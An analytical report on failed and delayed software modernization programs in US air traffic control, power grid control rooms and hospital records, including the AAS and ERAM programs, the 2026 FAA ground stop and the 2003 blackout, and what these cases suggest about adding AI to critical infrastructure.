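# What Troubled Modernization Programs in Air Traffic Control, Power Grids and Health Records Predict About AI in Critical Infrastructure

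## The three systems and where AI is being added

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure quickly endangers life or the economy. Air traffic control, electricity grids and hospitals are all examples, and each depends on software that has to work around the clock. For about forty years, governments, utilities and hospital groups have paid for modernization programs to replace or rebuild that software and the equipment it runs on. Some programs worked, but many finished years late, were cancelled, or did harm at go-live, when a site switches from the old system to the new one.

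Companies and public agencies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the same control rooms and wards. Nobody has decades of experience with that yet, so the older programs are the closest available evidence of how it might go. Their value as a guide depends partly on what the existing software does and what people do when it stops working.

### A flight changes hands

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, divides the airspace between mainland airports among 20 control centers. Each center divides its share into sectors by area and altitude. A radar controller talks to the pilots in a sector, and for most of the day a second controller sits alongside, typing entries and phoning neighboring controllers. They use software called ERAM, which, according to the FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization*, replaced an older system,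 Host, at all 20 centers.

AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control* describes how one controller passes a flight to the next, which is called a handoff. The software sends the flight plan to the next facility thirty minutes before the aircraft should reach its airspace. As the aircraft nears the boundary, its data block (the label with its identity, altitude and speed) starts to flash on both controllers' screens. The receiving controller presses a key to accept, and the first controller tells the pilot to change radio frequency. Sometimes the two controllers have to talk first. If an airliner is climbing out of Amarillo toward Fort Worth's airspace and Fort Worth already has traffic at 26,000 feet, the Fort Worth controller phones and asks for the climb to stop at 25,000. The Fort Worth controller accepts the handoff only when the new altitude appears in the data block.

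The keypress also determines who is responsible. The FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar*, part of the rulebook for controllers, requires the sending controller to complete the handoff before the aircraft enters the new airspace, and to resolve conflicts with other traffic before handing over radio contact. The receiving controller must check that the target on the screen matches its label before accepting the handoff. ERAM also projects flight paths and warns of conflicts, but the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* requires controllers to evaluate each alert themselves.

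The effects of a failure depend on which part fails. For *An Analysis of En Route Air Traffic Control System Usage*, Allendoerfer, Pai and Zingale (2006) asked experienced controllers to walk through several failures of the system that preceded ERAM. A controller whose display goes dark moves to a spare desk, which takes about five minutes if one is free nearby and about fifteen if it is elsewhere in the building. These times are rough because they come from two controllers' recollections. If all radar coverage of a sector fails, controllers ask pilots to report their positions, work from printed flight strips, and may put aircraft into holding patterns until the spacing between them is wider. If the flight data computer fails, the system stops providing call signs, flight plans and conflict alerts. Controllers then read flight plans over the phone to neighboring centers, where staff type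 them in.

A facility that cannot provide any services declares "ATC-Zero", one of two emergency levels that the FAA defines in *Air Traffic Control Operational Readiness and Contingency Planning* (2024). Other facilities then take over its airspace under plans agreed beforehand. *Temporary Operational Contingency Office (TOCO)* (2015), from the controllers' union NATCA, lists such events for 2014, including an ERAM failure at Los Angeles Center and a fire at Chicago Center. After the fire, controllers in Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Kansas City expanded the area shown on their screens to cover Chicago Center's airspace.

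### A power line nears its limit

Grid operators work with an energy management system (EMS), control-room software that collects thousands of measurements every few seconds, shows the state of the network, raises alarms and sends commands. *Real-time Assessment* (2017), published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the two EMS programs most relevant to this report. A state estimator combines the measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltage at every point. Contingency analysis then removes one piece of equipment at a time from the model and recalculates the flows to find what would overload if that piece failed.

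Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, work through an example. Three lines run side by side between two substations. One is out of service and the other two each carry 70 percent of their limit. Nothing is wrong yet. But if either line fails, its load shifts to the survivor:

70% + 70% = 140% of the limit

An operator can do that sum mentally. The contingency analysis gives a similar overload, 34.8 percent, which presumably differs because some of the power would take other routes. An overload of either size requires action. An overloaded wire heats up and sags, and if it touches a tree, protective relays disconnect it. Its load then moves to other lines, which may also overload, so a local fault can spread into a regional blackout.

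The grid operator acts before anything has failed. The operator tries the cheapest remedies first, such as switching lines in or out of service. If those are not enough, the operator changes which power stations run and how much power they produce, which costs money. Cutting off customers is the last resort. The operator tests the plan against other possible failures and submits it to a regional coordinator for approval. People still carry out most of this by talking to field crews and other control rooms. NERC requires a new assessment of possible failures at least every 30 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities run one every five minutes. For a region the size of the western grid, one assessment can cover more than 9,000 possible failures.

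Power keeps flowing when the EMS stops, but operators can no longer monitor the grid or get warnings that the next failure would be serious. If only the analysis programs fail, NERC suggests relying on the regional coordinator's tools or running a study offline with recent data. If the measurements are lost too, utilities can post staff at key substations to read the instruments and phone in the numbers. NERC calls these staff "human RTUs", after the remote terminal units that normally send the readings.

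### A drug order goes through a hospital

A drug order usually takes much the same path in any hospital. A doctor picks the drug, dose and schedule from menus in the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians record care, order drugs and tests, and read results. The software compares the order with the patient's recorded allergies and other medicines and warns the doctor of any clash. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. A pharmacist then reviews the order and releases the drug, often from a locked cabinet on the ward, and the dose appears on the nurse's worklist. At the bedside, the nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software checks both against the order and logs the time.

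These checks use only information that someone has entered in the right field. If an allergy is recorded in a scanned letter from another hospital but not in the allergy field, the system gives no warning.

When the EHR stops, the ward goes back to paper. Doctors write orders by hand, someone carries or phones them to the pharmacy, and nurses work from a printed or read-only copy of the medication list, which may be hours old. Pharmacists and nurses have to check for dangerous drug combinations themselves. Afterwards, staff enter everything that happened during the outage, and if they miss a dose, it will look to the next shift as if nobody gave it. A hospital is also less able than a control center to hand its work to a neighbor. It can divert ambulances, but it cannot quickly transfer the patients already in its beds.

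### Why the old systems stay

All three systems run day and night. Air traffic controllers handle up to 45,000 flights a day, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. *Situational Awareness*, by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the US grid, cites a run-time of 99.99 percent for grid control systems, or about 53 minutes of outage a year. A new system therefore has to replace a legacy system, the older one still in service, while people are depending on it.

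Local rules are another obstacle. The FAA's handoff procedure applies unless two facilities have agreed otherwise in writing, and many have. Grid operators keep written procedures for the weak points of their own network, and Anderson and colleagues note that operators regard each transformer or switch as an individual, with its own sound and stiffness in the crank handle. Much of this never reaches a specification. Connections to other systems are also an obstacle, because each can break separately. A large hospital's EHR may exchange data with hundreds of other systems, including laboratory analyzers, drug cabinets, imaging archives and insurers.

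The US Department of Veterans Affairs has used its health record software for more than 30 years. Since 2001 it has abandoned three attempts to replace the software because of planning problems, high costs and missing capabilities, and it began a fourth in 2017, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2025).

Keeping the old equipment is not safe either. On January 11, 2023, the FAA system that sends safety notices to flight crews, then over 30 years old, went down. The FAA held all departures for about two hours, and airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights. The FAA then rated all 138 of its air traffic systems from A, the least sustainable, to E. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) reports that 51 systems were unsustainable (rated A or B) and another 54 were potentially unsustainable (rated C). Of those 105 systems, 58 were critical to the safety and efficiency of the airspace.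 The FAA had trouble finding spare parts for 61 of the 105 and people who knew how to maintain 62 of them.

These ratings measure whether the FAA has the parts, money and staff to keep a system going, not how likely the system is to fail. They also do not depend on age alone. Forty of the 105 systems had been in use for over 30 years, but one critical system with the worst rating was two years old. In May 2024 the FAA had 17 critical systems that GAO found especially concerning, and any planned replacements were at least six years away. The agency has since begun another, faster rebuild.

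### Integration, verification and operator deskilling

Integration is the work of making a new component fit the systems, data and working practices already in place. When an aircraft passes between two air traffic control facilities, the letters "AMB" can appear in its data block, meaning that the two facilities' computers have different positions for the aircraft. Each computer may be working as designed, with the fault in how they work together. The FAA's remedy is for a controller at one facility to tell the other.

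Verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets its requirements, including in rare conditions. Earlier FAA simulations of new controller displays had used a busy but ordinary day, so they could not show how well a display would work during a radar failure. Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted ERAM's testers to cover such cases. They gave the example of a command that brings up details of nearby airports, which a controller needs when a pilot in trouble has to land at the nearest suitable runway. It ranked 77th of 134 commands in everyday use, so a test plan built around the most common commands would probably have left it out.

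Operator deskilling occurs when people lose, or never develop, the skill to do a task unaided because automation usually does it. Controllers who always have radar get little practice in keeping aircraft apart using only reported positions. The same FAA researchers warned that such controllers may be out of practice when the radar fails, and that the airspace with the best radar coverage usually has the most traffic. Their warning was based on expert opinion, not on measurements of performance.

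### Three uses of AI

Some uses of AI in these workplaces are closer to the equipment than others, and the risks change with that distance. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight partner agencies, sorts the uses by layer. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office computing.

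AI used for paperwork and summaries is the furthest from direct control of equipment or treatment. CISA places large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly in the business layers, where they work on reports and schedules. A similar use in hospitals is software that drafts notes on patient visits. An error in these documents doesn't directly flip a switch or give a drug, but it can still harm a patient if, for example, a summary omits an allergy and the next doctor relies on it.

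Advisory AI makes a recommendation that a person acts on. A model might detect early signs of wear in a generator or suggest which line to switch. Older software, such as ERAM's conflict alerts, already fills this role, so in many places AI would replace automation that has been in use for years. In 2024, Anderson and colleagues found few if any AI tools for contingency analysis in utility control rooms. They attributed this to the grid's constantly changing layout, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data.

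Closed-loop AI acts on the system itself. CISA notes that some modern industrial controllers already run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads. Grids have long used conventional automation for similar work, such as adjusting generator output. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to keep a way back to ordinary automation or manual work. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills. The manual fallback would then be of little use.

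### What each kind of evidence can support

Official inquiries can reconstruct how one program failed, decision by decision, but they mostly cover disasters, so they cannot show how common disasters are. Statistics on many projects can show how often programs run late or over budget and by how much, but seldom why. Before-and-after studies can show whether switching systems changed a hospital's deaths, errors or delays, as long as nothing else important changed at the same time. Experiments can isolate how automation affects the people using it, but they usually last only hours in a simulator, while real deskilling might take years. Engineers can use reliability theory to calculate how much failure-free testing would justify a claim that failures are rare, given assumptions about how closely the tests resemble real use.

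A forecast that an AI project will miss its deadline therefore needs project statistics, however vivid the inquiries are. Those statistics are almost no help in predicting whether nurses will stop noticing what an AI tool misses, so that forecast needs experiments.

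## Inquiries into air traffic control programs

The FAA has been trying to replace the core of its air traffic control system since 1981, and auditors have followed the effort for most of that time. GAO first questioned the plans for the agency's biggest project in 1985, and in September 2026 it reported on the latest rebuild. Because the same agency has attempted similar work several times, the inquiries can be used to compare a program that collapsed with one that went into daily use.

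### The Advanced Automation System

In the early 1980s, with air traffic growing and its equipment deteriorating, the FAA began a modernization program that eventually included more than 200 projects. According to GAO, by 1997 the agency expected to spend over $34 billion on them between 1982 and 2003. The centerpiece was the Advanced Automation System (AAS), which was meant to replace the computers, software and workstations in airport towers, in the terminal facilities that separate aircraft near airports, and in the en route centers that handle the rest of each flight. The FAA also planned to merge more than 230 terminal and en route facilities into 23.

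Li (1994), in *Advanced Automation System*, described the plan to Congress shortly before the FAA restructured it. Li, a GAO official, listed five parts:

- The Peripheral Adapter Module Replacement Item (PAMRI) connected en route centers to radars, weather processors and other outside systems. It was the simplest part, and by 1994 it was running at all 20 mainland centers.
- The Initial Sector Suite System (ISSS) would give en route controllers new workstations with color radar screens. Later parts would build on its hardware and software, and IBM, the main contractor, had spent most of its effort there.
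- The Terminal Advanced Automation System would do the same for terminal facilities.
- The Tower Control Computer Complex would equip airport towers.
- The Area Control Computer Complex would replace Host, the main computer at the en route centers, and run the most advanced automation.

That automation, called Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), would process flight plans, detect future conflicts between aircraft and work out how to resolve them, so that controllers could approve more direct routes. The FAA eventually divided it into three versions: an early one that would detect conflicts and later suggest solutions, an "introductory" one planned for 1999, and a fully automated one planned for 2000.

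Most of the expected benefit to airlines came from AERA. The Volpe Center, a research arm of the Transportation Department, estimated that AERA and the computers it ran on would save airlines more than $1 billion over three years. Yet Li reported that, by the FAA's own reckoning, the introductory version could offer airlines the same benefits as the fully automated one, because the two differed only in how much was automatic. The estimate left out any savings for the FAA, such as needing fewer controllers. Closed-loop AI raises the same question of whether full automation is worth adding wherever an advisory version would capture most of the gain.

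AAS also had to keep working when parts of it failed. Its software had to complete hundreds of functions in cycles lasting seconds, detect failures, and recover without losing data. Accounts of the program usually give the requirement as about three seconds of downtime a year, compared with roughly 53 minutes for the grid control systems described earlier. Nearly six years after signing the contract, the FAA still hadn't decided how to keep AAS available while technicians upgraded its software or rebuilt its database after a failure. The proposed solutions would have cost about $350 million.

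### How AAS fell behind

IBM and Hughes Aircraft produced competing designs from 1984. In July 1988 the FAA chose IBM to build the system and expected the work to finish in 1998. By early 1993 the new en route workstations were about three years late. In March 1994 an FAA task force forecast a further delay of 9 to 31 months, with 20 months the most likely.

Li put much of the blame on the plan's ambition. The FAA and IBM both misjudged how hard the software would be, so they agreed to dates they could not meet. Terminal workstations and the later versions of AERA depended on ISSS software, so when ISSS fell behind schedule, they were likely to fall behind too. The FAA was also paying for much of the software work under a contract that covered IBM's costs plus an incentive fee, so delays increased what it paid.

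Weak oversight hid how far behind the work was. In 1992 the Volpe Center advised the FAA to put more staff in the branch that monitored software development, and the agency added two people. In 1993 the FAA placed a team at IBM, made the program director report to the head of the agency, and agreed with IBM on five checkpoints for ISSS.

IBM passed the first three checkpoints on time and the fourth two weeks late. The fourth included a stability test in which the software had to run for 25 hours on 62 consoles, and it ran for 49 hours. But the contract required 210 consoles to run continuously, so the result was weak evidence that ISSS would meet the contract.

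Other measures looked much worse. In March 1994, IBM had almost 2,100 open problem reports and rated about 800 of them as emergency, test-critical or high priority. The FAA's manager for ISSS thought that only 400 needed fixing before formal tests. The task force also put software volatility, the amount of code programmers must add, change or delete to meet requirements, at about 100 percent, which means IBM was reworking roughly as much code as the whole system contained.

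Requirements also kept changing. Controllers used paper strips to track flights, and the FAA took years to decide what the electronic replacement should look like. It was also slow to settle the format of the radar screens. IBM's managers said this indecision was an important reason for the delays. IBM had an interest in blaming the FAA, but Li and the Volpe Center also found that unresolved requirements had held up the work.

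In 1993, the FAA dropped most of its plan to merge facilities. The terminal system now had to work on its own, which added an estimated $100 million in costs. Changes to ISSS added another $100 million. The FAA also planned to spend about $350 million on about 170 other systems for terminal facilities it no longer intended to merge.

Some people blamed Congress and federal purchasing rules instead, and wanted to move air traffic control into a separate corporation free of both. Li disagreed. The government had requested just over $2.9 billion for AAS, and Congress had provided about $2.6 billion, or roughly 90 percent. Congress had withheld some of the rest because the software was late. Most purchasing rules govern how an agency awards a contract, and the trouble came after the award.

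### What AAS cost and what survived

People quote very different sums for AAS because they are measuring different things.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | Original estimate of the total cost, as GAO gave it in 1997 |
| $4.3 billion | FAA estimate at the 1988 contract award, excluding $436 million in research and development |
| $5.9 billion | FAA estimate in late 1993 |
| $6.9 billion | The task force's most likely figure in March 1994, if nothing changed |
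| $7.6 billion | Estimate that GAO gives for the point when the FAA restructured the program in 1994 |
| $2.6 billion | Money that Congress had appropriated by April 1994 |
| $0.7 billion | Spending on the competing designs, before the main contract |

The common claim that the cost tripled compares two forecasts for the finished system, $2.5 billion and $7.6 billion, but the FAA never finished it. The $2.6 billion figure is closer to what the public paid. None of these figures measures waste, because the FAA kept some of the work. Later writers often say that about $1.5 billion was wasted, which is a judgment about how much of the spending produced nothing usable.

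The FAA cancelled the terminal system and the Area Control Computer Complex in 1994 and cut back the tower system. It replaced ISSS with a simpler workstation project, whose workstations reached all the en route centers by 2000. PAMRI was already in service. Some of the research behind AERA went into a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft, a function ERAM later took over. Controllers still decide what to do about each alert.

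### ERAM

After AAS, the FAA replaced the software at each kind of facility separately. ERAM covers only the en route centers. Lockheed Martin built it after acquiring the former IBM business that had worked on AAS. The two programs therefore differed more in what the FAA asked for than in who did the work.

The FAA budgeted about $2.1 billion and planned to have ERAM running at all 20 centers by the end of 2010. The software passed its tests at the FAA's technical center, and the agency accepted it. Serious faults appeared when controllers at the first sites, Salt Lake City and Seattle, began using it with live traffic. ERAM sometimes attached one aircraft's flight data to another, and controllers had trouble handing flights to neighboring facilities. The centers went back to Host while programmers worked on the faults.

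In 1994, Li warned about the FAA's plan to accept ISSS before testing some of its critical functions. Once the government has formally accepted a system, it is much harder to hold the contractor responsible for the system's performance.

In 2011 the FAA added $330 million to ERAM's budget and moved the completion date to 2014. The last center switched fully to ERAM in March 2015, more than four years later than first planned.

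ERAM was late and over budget, but it worked. Its scope was narrower than that of AAS, since the FAA was not merging facilities at the same time or trying to automate controllers' decisions, and it had already replaced the workstations. Controllers also took a larger part in finding and ranking faults once the first sites ran into trouble. Because Host was still available, a center could try ERAM during quiet hours and switch back if something went wrong. One success can't show which of these differences mattered most, but the ability to switch back was probably important because the technical center's tests had missed faults that appeared only in live use.

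Some faults stayed hidden even in live use. In April 2014 a U-2 spy plane filed a complicated flight plan through the airspace of Los Angeles Center. ERAM treated the plane as a low-altitude flight and tried to check it against a huge number of possible conflicts. The calculation used so much memory that it interrupted the processing of other flights, and the FAA stopped traffic in the area. This was a latent fault, a defect that goes unnoticed in a working system until an unusual input or load triggers it. A single unusual flight plan later stopped British flight-planning software too.

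### The current rebuild

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the FAA's latest program, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, in May 2025. Congress appropriated $12.5 billion that July, and in December the FAA chose Peraton to coordinate the work. The first phase covers communications, surveillance, weather and training systems, and the FAA aims to finish it by December 2028. The agency also plans to replace its voice radio systems nine years earlier than it had intended.

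The second phase includes new automation software to track aircraft and manage traffic. GAO reported in September 2026 that the FAA expected this phase to cost about $10.2 billion, not including buildings, but had no date for starting or finishing it. As with AAS, the hardest software comes last. But much of the first phase, such as new cables and radios, should be useful even if the second is never delivered, which is an advantage over AAS.

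GAO found no full estimate of the rebuild's lifetime cost. In June 2026 the FAA provided rough figures for the first phase but could not supply the analysis behind them. The figures omitted the government's own costs and most of the cost of operating the new equipment. In September FAA head Bryan Bedford put the cost of the first phase at $16 billion. Ryan (2026) reported in *Bedford* that the agency was covering the gap from its regular equipment budget.

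GAO had raised similar complaints in 1997. It compared the FAA's cost estimating with six practices that software experts considered necessary for reliable estimates, such as keeping a record of past estimates and actual costs. The FAA partly followed one practice and none of the other five. The FAA also presented each estimate as a single number, without indicating how uncertain it was.

The FAA had 11,389 schedules for individual projects but no overall schedule that combined them. Different projects were due to install equipment at the same sites, and the FAA generally had not tried to coordinate the visits to reduce disruption to controllers. FAA officials said they planned to fix this but could not say when. The Transportation Department partly agreed with GAO's recommendations to produce a full cost estimate and a combined schedule.

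These criticisms concern the planning, but some of the physical work has gone quickly. By May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines with fiber-optic cable. On December 1 Bedford told Congress that the FAA had replaced about 3,700 and had 1,500 left.

At the same hearing, Representative Troy Nehls called NextGen, the modernization effort the FAA began in 2003, an "absolute failure" and said the agency had deployed less than 20 percent of it. Bedford replied that the new program would not be a repeat of NextGen (Skinner, 2026, *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*). Nehls's description goes too far, since the FAA treated ERAM as a foundation of NextGen and controllers use it every day. But Bedford's assurance is hard to assess without the cost estimate and schedule GAO asked for.

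### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

The hearing took place because a routine upgrade had halted departures across the country less than three weeks earlier. The contractor L3Harris runs the FAA's telecommunications network, which carries radio and radar signals between remote sites and control centers. Much of the network uses an old method that gives each connection fixed time slots on a line, and L3Harris has been installing devices that translate between this method and a modern data network.

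MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports Bedford's testimony about the installation at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Technicians tried to install a new device on October 21 and failed. They returned on November 13 and had trouble again. Bedford said the device "couldn't configure itself properly" because of a fault in the main fiber-optic line, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). A technician forced the installation through anyway, which set off a cascade of messages on a backup copper line, and the messages then spread through the network.

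The flood amounted to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to the FAA account reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The older equipment could not handle the load, and radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centers, at times on both the primary and backup lines. A backup helps only if it can survive whatever disables the primary, and here the same flood reached both.

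The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA halted departures as a precaution, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked network traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., ending the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The FAA later switched off the function that caused the flood on about 60 similar devices and paused new installations.

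The companies involved disagree about the cause. In a November 30 statement, L3Harris (2026) said it had investigated the problem with the FAA and its hardware suppliers. It blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct data through a network, and said a recent change from copper to fiber on one circuit had made the problem worse. It asked the router's manufacturer, which it did not name, to change the software.

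Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose Juniper business made the new device, denies that its product failed. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes HPE as saying that the device "performed exactly as it was configured". HPE also says that the device is not a router, and that the company does not make the router that needs new software. The FAA has said that the upgrade was replacing old Cisco routers. Cisco has declined to comment.

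Duffy gave the Senate a third account on December 2. He said that L3Harris had misconfigured the device and had not monitored the network adequately, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). He also said that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate and that people with the right technical skills were hard to find. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, and whether the company had misrepresented any of it. L3Harris said it would cooperate, but disputed Duffy's separate claim that it had failed to hand over network test logs.

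These accounts are largely compatible. A device can follow its settings exactly, the settings can be wrong for that site, and older equipment can react badly to the resulting messages. The government said that 68 similar devices had caused no problems elsewhere. Bedford said that three elements had to combine at the same moment, which exposed a design flaw that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed. He called bad installation only the preliminary root cause, and the inspector general's findings may change this account.

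On any of these versions, it was an integration failure, even though L3Harris says it had spent years testing the hardware and software on the network. The risk was hard to foresee because each site that moves from copper to fiber creates a new mixture of old and new equipment, and some mixtures last only until the next upgrade. Adding an AI tool to a control room would pose the same difficulty. A clean record at 68 sites would be good evidence that the tool works in similar conditions, but weaker evidence that it would work at a site with a faulty line and different equipment behind it.

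Published counts of the disruption range from about 5,000 to 18,000 flights. ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026) reports nearly 5,000 cancellations by about 8 p.m. on the day of the ground stop. Burke gives nearly 10,000 flights for the ground stop and its aftermath. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) gives the largest figure, more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days, which presumably includes delays as well as cancellations.

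A step in replacing old equipment triggered the event, and the old equipment helped a local fault to spread. The event is therefore also evidence about the risks of modernizing. The 2023 outage of the safety notice system shows the danger of leaving old equipment in place, and the FAA has to manage both risks at once. President Trump blamed the age of the system, and Duffy nearly doubled his request for new funding, to about $50 billion. More money alone would not have stopped a technician from forcing through an installation that had already failed once.

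### Hindsight and selection

People who read an inquiry already know how things turned out, so they tend to overestimate how easy the outcome was to predict, which is called hindsight bias. Technicians have completed about 3,700 conversions from copper to fiber, and others besides the one in El Dorado may well have needed a second visit. The failed attempt there on October 21 looks like an obvious warning now because we know what followed. Without knowing how many other conversions needed a second visit, and what happened next in those cases, nobody can say whether the decision on November 13 was unusually reckless or fairly normal.

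This objection applies less to the AAS inquiries, because GAO put many of its doubts in writing before the outcome was known. It questioned the FAA's plans in 1985, called the strategy for buying AAS risky in 1986, and predicted further delays in 1990. Those warnings came true. But to judge how much weight to give the next one, we would need to know how often GAO has issued similar warnings about programs that turned out well, since auditors look for problems and rarely get into trouble for warning too much.

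GAO's 2026 report will be a fairer test because GAO warned in advance that poor cost and schedule planning makes overruns and delays more likely. Part of the result will be known by December 2028, the FAA's deadline. The ground stop is not an early confirmation, because GAO had criticized how the FAA scheduled work at its sites, which is a different problem from two incompatible pieces of network equipment.

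Selection is a separate difficulty, because failed programs alone can't show what distinguishes them from successful ones. If inquiries found changing requirements in eight out of ten failed programs, that wouldn't help predict failure if eight out of ten successful programs had changed theirs too. GAO's explanation of AAS is persuasive because Li could trace how particular decisions led to particular costs and delays, but it can't show how often an ambitious plan or an indecisive customer causes a program to fail. ERAM offers some comparison, but it is only one program, and the FAA designed it after seeing AAS fail.

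Explaining a failure does not guarantee that anyone will prevent the next one. In 2009, an FAA network outage delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, as Hanson notes. Seventeen years later, Duffy blamed the same contractor's configuration of another network device.

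L3Harris says it has moved thousands of sites and connections to fiber, largely without interrupting service. Congress held no hearings on those moves, so there is little public evidence about whether or how the technicians worked differently.

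## Inquiries into grid control systems

Both old and new software have failed in grid control rooms. In Ohio in 2003, the fault was in a system the utility had already decided to replace. On Long Island in 2020, it was in a two-month-old upgrade. Britain's grid operator gave up on one replacement for its dispatch software and is building another in small steps. A Texas program ran almost two years late and far over budget, but the new system started smoothly.

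### Ohio, August 14, 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. It began on the network of FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron. *August 14th Blackout*, published by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force in April 2004, reconstructs the afternoon from phone recordings, logs and computer models.

The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), lost its view of the network first. Its job included warning FirstEnergy of dangerous conditions. At about 12:15 p.m., MISO's state estimator produced a result too far from the actual measurements to trust. The model had the wrong status for a line that was out of service, because MISO had not yet set up the link that would update it automatically. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good result by 1:00. But while looking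 for the problem, the analyst had switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

Nobody noticed the problem until about 2:40. By then a tree had knocked out another line, in southern Ohio. That line's status did not reach the model automatically either, so the state estimator failed again. A MISO operator then wrongly told the engineer that the line was in service. The state estimator and the contingency analysis that relies on it were not fully back until 4:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread. MISO regarded both programs as still under development. It had its own integration failure, because its staff relied on new software before anyone had connected all the data.

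FirstEnergy's control room, meanwhile, had lost its alarms. Its EMS, a General Electric (GE) product called XA/21, was supposed to sound an alarm whenever a line disconnected or a voltage went out of range. GE later traced the failure to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act with a particular timing. According to GE's explanation in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), a coding error let two processes write to the same block of data at once, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

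New data piled up behind the stalled alarm program until it exceeded the available memory. At 2:41 the server hosting the program failed, and a backup took over automatically. But the backup received the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when the same fault disables both a system and its backup, and the FAA's ground stop involved one too.

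| Time (p.m.) | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 | Voltages are low | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 2:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm sounds; a neighboring utility phones at 2:32 |
| 3:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and fails at 44% of its rating | Nobody knows |
| 3:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and fails at 88% of its rating | Nobody knows; MISO phones at 3:36 about a possible overload |
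| 3:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good at 93% of its emergency rating | At 3:42 an operator tells the computer staff that the screens are not updating |
| 3:45 | Smaller lines are overloading and failing one after another | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 4:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the blackout spreads | Operators can no longer stop it |

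The rest of the EMS continued to collect accurate data. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the screens by hand. This would sometimes have been slow, because with both servers down, a screen that normally refreshed within three seconds could take 59. But the EMS had no alarm to report that its alarms had failed, so the failure looked the same as a period with nothing to report. Even the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, while their pens drew flat lines from the last valid reading.

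FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages when the servers failed, but they did not tell the operators. They restarted the main server at 3:08. Diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, although the alarm program was still frozen. Nobody asked the operators whether any alarms were arriving.

Several outsiders phoned FirstEnergy with accurate information. When American Electric Power (AEP), the neighboring utility, called a second time about a line the two companies shared, a FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. AEP's instruments were working and had correctly recorded the event, but the false reassurance led AEP to treat the recording as a "fluke".

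The task force's models suggest that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of what FirstEnergy was supplying, could have kept the blackout from spreading. The company never tried, because for most of the afternoon its operators did not know they had an emergency.

People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the software. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) looks for causes in the decisions of people and organizations, and rejects the idea that an event such as "the alarm processor failed" was a cause. FirstEnergy made many bad decisions. It let trees grow into the path of its lines, gave operators no simulator training, and did not routinely check what the next failure would do. The alarm program had also failed before, and the company was running an outdated version of a system it had installed in 1995. Still, working alarms would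 have alerted the operators to the problem on the Harding–Chamberlin line an hour before the blackout spread.

GE said the software had run for more than three million hours, or about 340 years for a single copy, without triggering the fault. Investigators took roughly eight weeks to find it and could reproduce it only by inserting delays into the code. Mike Unum, a GE manager, doubted that more testing would have caught it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed software makers for ignoring research on designing reliable systems.

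Whichever of them was right, a simpler safeguard would have helped. A separate program could have checked every minute that alarms were still getting through and warned the operators if they weren't. An AI tool that alerts operators only when it detects trouble would need the same kind of check.

### Long Island, August 2020

The Long Island Power Authority (LIPA) owns a grid with about 1.1 million customers and pays a private company, PSEG Long Island, to run it. In June 2020 PSEG upgraded its outage management system from version 5.5 to 6.7. Unlike an EMS, an outage management system gathers outage reports from customers and sensors, identifies the equipment that has probably failed, sends work to repair crews and estimates when power will return.

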